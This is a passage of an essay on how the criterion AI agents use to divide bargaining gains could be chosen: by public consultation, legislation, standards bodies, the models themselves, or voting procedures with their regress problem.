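How votes are counted also matters. The experiment chose the rule for the final rounds by lottery rather than by majority. Each rule's chance equaled its share of the group's votes, which removed any reason to vote tactically. If the two concertgoers vote on a criterion, a majority count gives a tie. The lottery gives an even chance of the sum or equal gains, for expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), the same as the Nash solution.

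### Asking the public

AI companies have also asked the public directly how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic had a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans propose values for a language model and vote on each other's proposals on the online platform Polis. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the results became 75 principles, which the company compared with its own 58. Anthropic put the overlap in values at about 50%. The researchers then trained one model on each list. To their knowledge, the model trained on the public's list was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

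OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not confer enough legitimacy.

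The most recent exercise, Anthropic's survey published in June 2026, asked about hopes, fears and regulation. Neither it nor OpenAI's exercise reports a question about how agents should divide gains between parties. Participants in the 2023 exercise could have raised the subject themselves, but an agent could not use a principle such as "be fair to everyone" to choose between Bach and Stravinsky. OpenAI notes that its participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another, whereas a welfare criterion is a rule for making trade-offs.

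In all these exercises the company picked the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate. Others want more independent bodies. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, and Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore's assembly would consider the pace of AI development, but a similar one could hear evidence on welfare criteria. Few people have an opinion on the Nash product, so members would need time to work through examples, and an assembly would give them that time.

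### Legislators and standards bodies

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) prefers principles that come from a fair process of public deliberation, but regards governments as best placed to make law for AI. A legislature has authority over both sides of a deal and answers to voters. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, although far fewer trusted it to make the decisions. Critics usually object that legislation is slow and applies only within a country's borders. Large sellers may also lobby harder than buyers, because a rule that moves one dollar per deal from buyers to sellers would earn a large seller a lot and cost any one buyer very little.

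Legislators sometimes prescribe how to divide things. In bankruptcy, creditors of the same rank generally share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If $60,000 remains for two creditors owed $100,000 and $50,000, they get $40,000 and $20,000. Equalizing gains or maximizing the Nash product would give them $30,000 each, if money is worth the same to both and they would otherwise get nothing.

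In ordinary bargaining, the law mostly restricts methods such as fraud and coercion and leaves the division to the parties. American labour law, for instance, requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith but explicitly does not require either to make a concession.

None of the recent American measures on AI that McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* sets a criterion for dividing gains between parties. These measures include a federal order against "woke" AI, rules for government purchases, and state and city laws on discrimination in hiring. McMullan and Frazier also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would block many attempts to dictate the values in a developer's constitution, but that rules about conduct are more likely to survive. Their example is a duty on agents that carry out contracts to act in good faith. Such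 a duty would stop an agent from cheating on an agreed price, but it wouldn't determine what the price should be.

By the same reasoning, a law that required developers to write "equalise gains" into their constitutions would be vulnerable to legal challenge, while a law on how agents may set prices in a particular market might stand. McMullan and Frazier think governments could also require developers to disclose whether their constitutions contain certain provisions. An agent's counterparty could then learn which criterion the agent had been given, if the developer had chosen one.

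Technical protocols have mostly covered communication. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, as released in 2025, standardised how agents describe their skills and exchange messages and tasks, but left the terms of any deal to the agents. A standards body could add a field in which each agent declares the criteria it accepts. This would help agents avoid applying different criteria without prescribing one, and engineers could agree on the field more easily than on a criterion. But agents that insist on one criterion would also learn which partners are flexible.

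### The agents themselves

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) argues for consulting language models. People can't really forget their wealth or nationality behind a veil of ignorance, but a language model has neither, and its training data contain the arguments of rich and poor alike. Its judgments might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere". Models already have a small part in writing their own rules, since Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

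Neuman acknowledges that a model has no personal stake in tax rates but may reflect the interests of whoever built it, and that its calm tone may come from training that rewards caution. If so, letting agents choose the criterion would partly mean letting developers choose it, less openly. Whoever wrote the prompt would also have some influence, since models' answers depend on how the question is worded.

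Neuman suggests testing whether a model's judgments remain defensible when the groups in a case swap identities. This is a good test for favouritism, but it doesn't help us choose among the sum, equal gains and the Nash product, because all three pass it. Models seem more useful as advisers that work out the results of applying each criterion in a thousand cases and leave the decision to the people it will affect.

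### A rule for choosing the rule

Someone has to design each of these procedures. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, can help developers handle conflicting feedback. But as Seth Baum had pointed out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), someone must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what they are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*). These are ethical decisions, and Baum argues that designers can't leave them to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can start combining views.

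The last of the three can decide the result by itself. Suppose nine people vote on the criterion for the concert game:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum | Nash product | Equal gains |
| 3 | Equal gains | Nash product | Sum |
| 2 | Nash product | Equal gains | Sum |

If the criterion with the most first choices wins, the sum wins with four votes. If the top two go to a run-off, equal gains beats the sum 5 to 4. If the nine people vote on each pair of criteria, the Nash product wins, beating the sum 5 to 4 and equal gains 6 to 3. They could vote on which method to use, but they would need a method for that vote too.

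Gabriel mentions this "prospect of regress" and hopes that democratic discussion can still identify the better proposals. The regress is sometimes less serious than it looks. In this game, the criteria lie on a line from never choosing Bach to always choosing it. If all voters prefer criteria closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a pairwise vote, so Arrow's problem doesn't arise. But the voters must first accept pairwise voting, and there is no middle voter when there are only two principals.

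Using the criteria themselves to choose among them doesn't help, because each one ranks itself first. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson have studied a similar property of voting rules. They call a rule *self-stable* if a group using it would not vote to replace it. Self-stability is a reason to expect a rule to last, but several rules can be self-stable.

A written constitution stops the regress by naming who may amend it. That works for a country whose citizens accept the document, but the public doesn't ratify a company's constitution, and no independent court interprets it. The veil of ignorance would stop the regress if everyone behind it reasoned alike, but Harsanyi's observer chooses Bach and a maximin reasoner chooses Stravinsky. A vote stops it among people who already accept a voting method. Two firms in the same country usually share a legislature, while the principals of two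 agents from different countries may share only the platform where the agents met.

The first choice of procedure for such agents will be partly arbitrary, but it will do less harm if it is easy to revise. Gabriel wants any process to allow for the possibility that most people are morally mistaken, as they often have been. A platform could set a default criterion that lapses after two years unless a new panel renews it, and publish who gained and who lost under it. The panel would need members from the groups that lost, because those who gained would have a strong reason to renew it.
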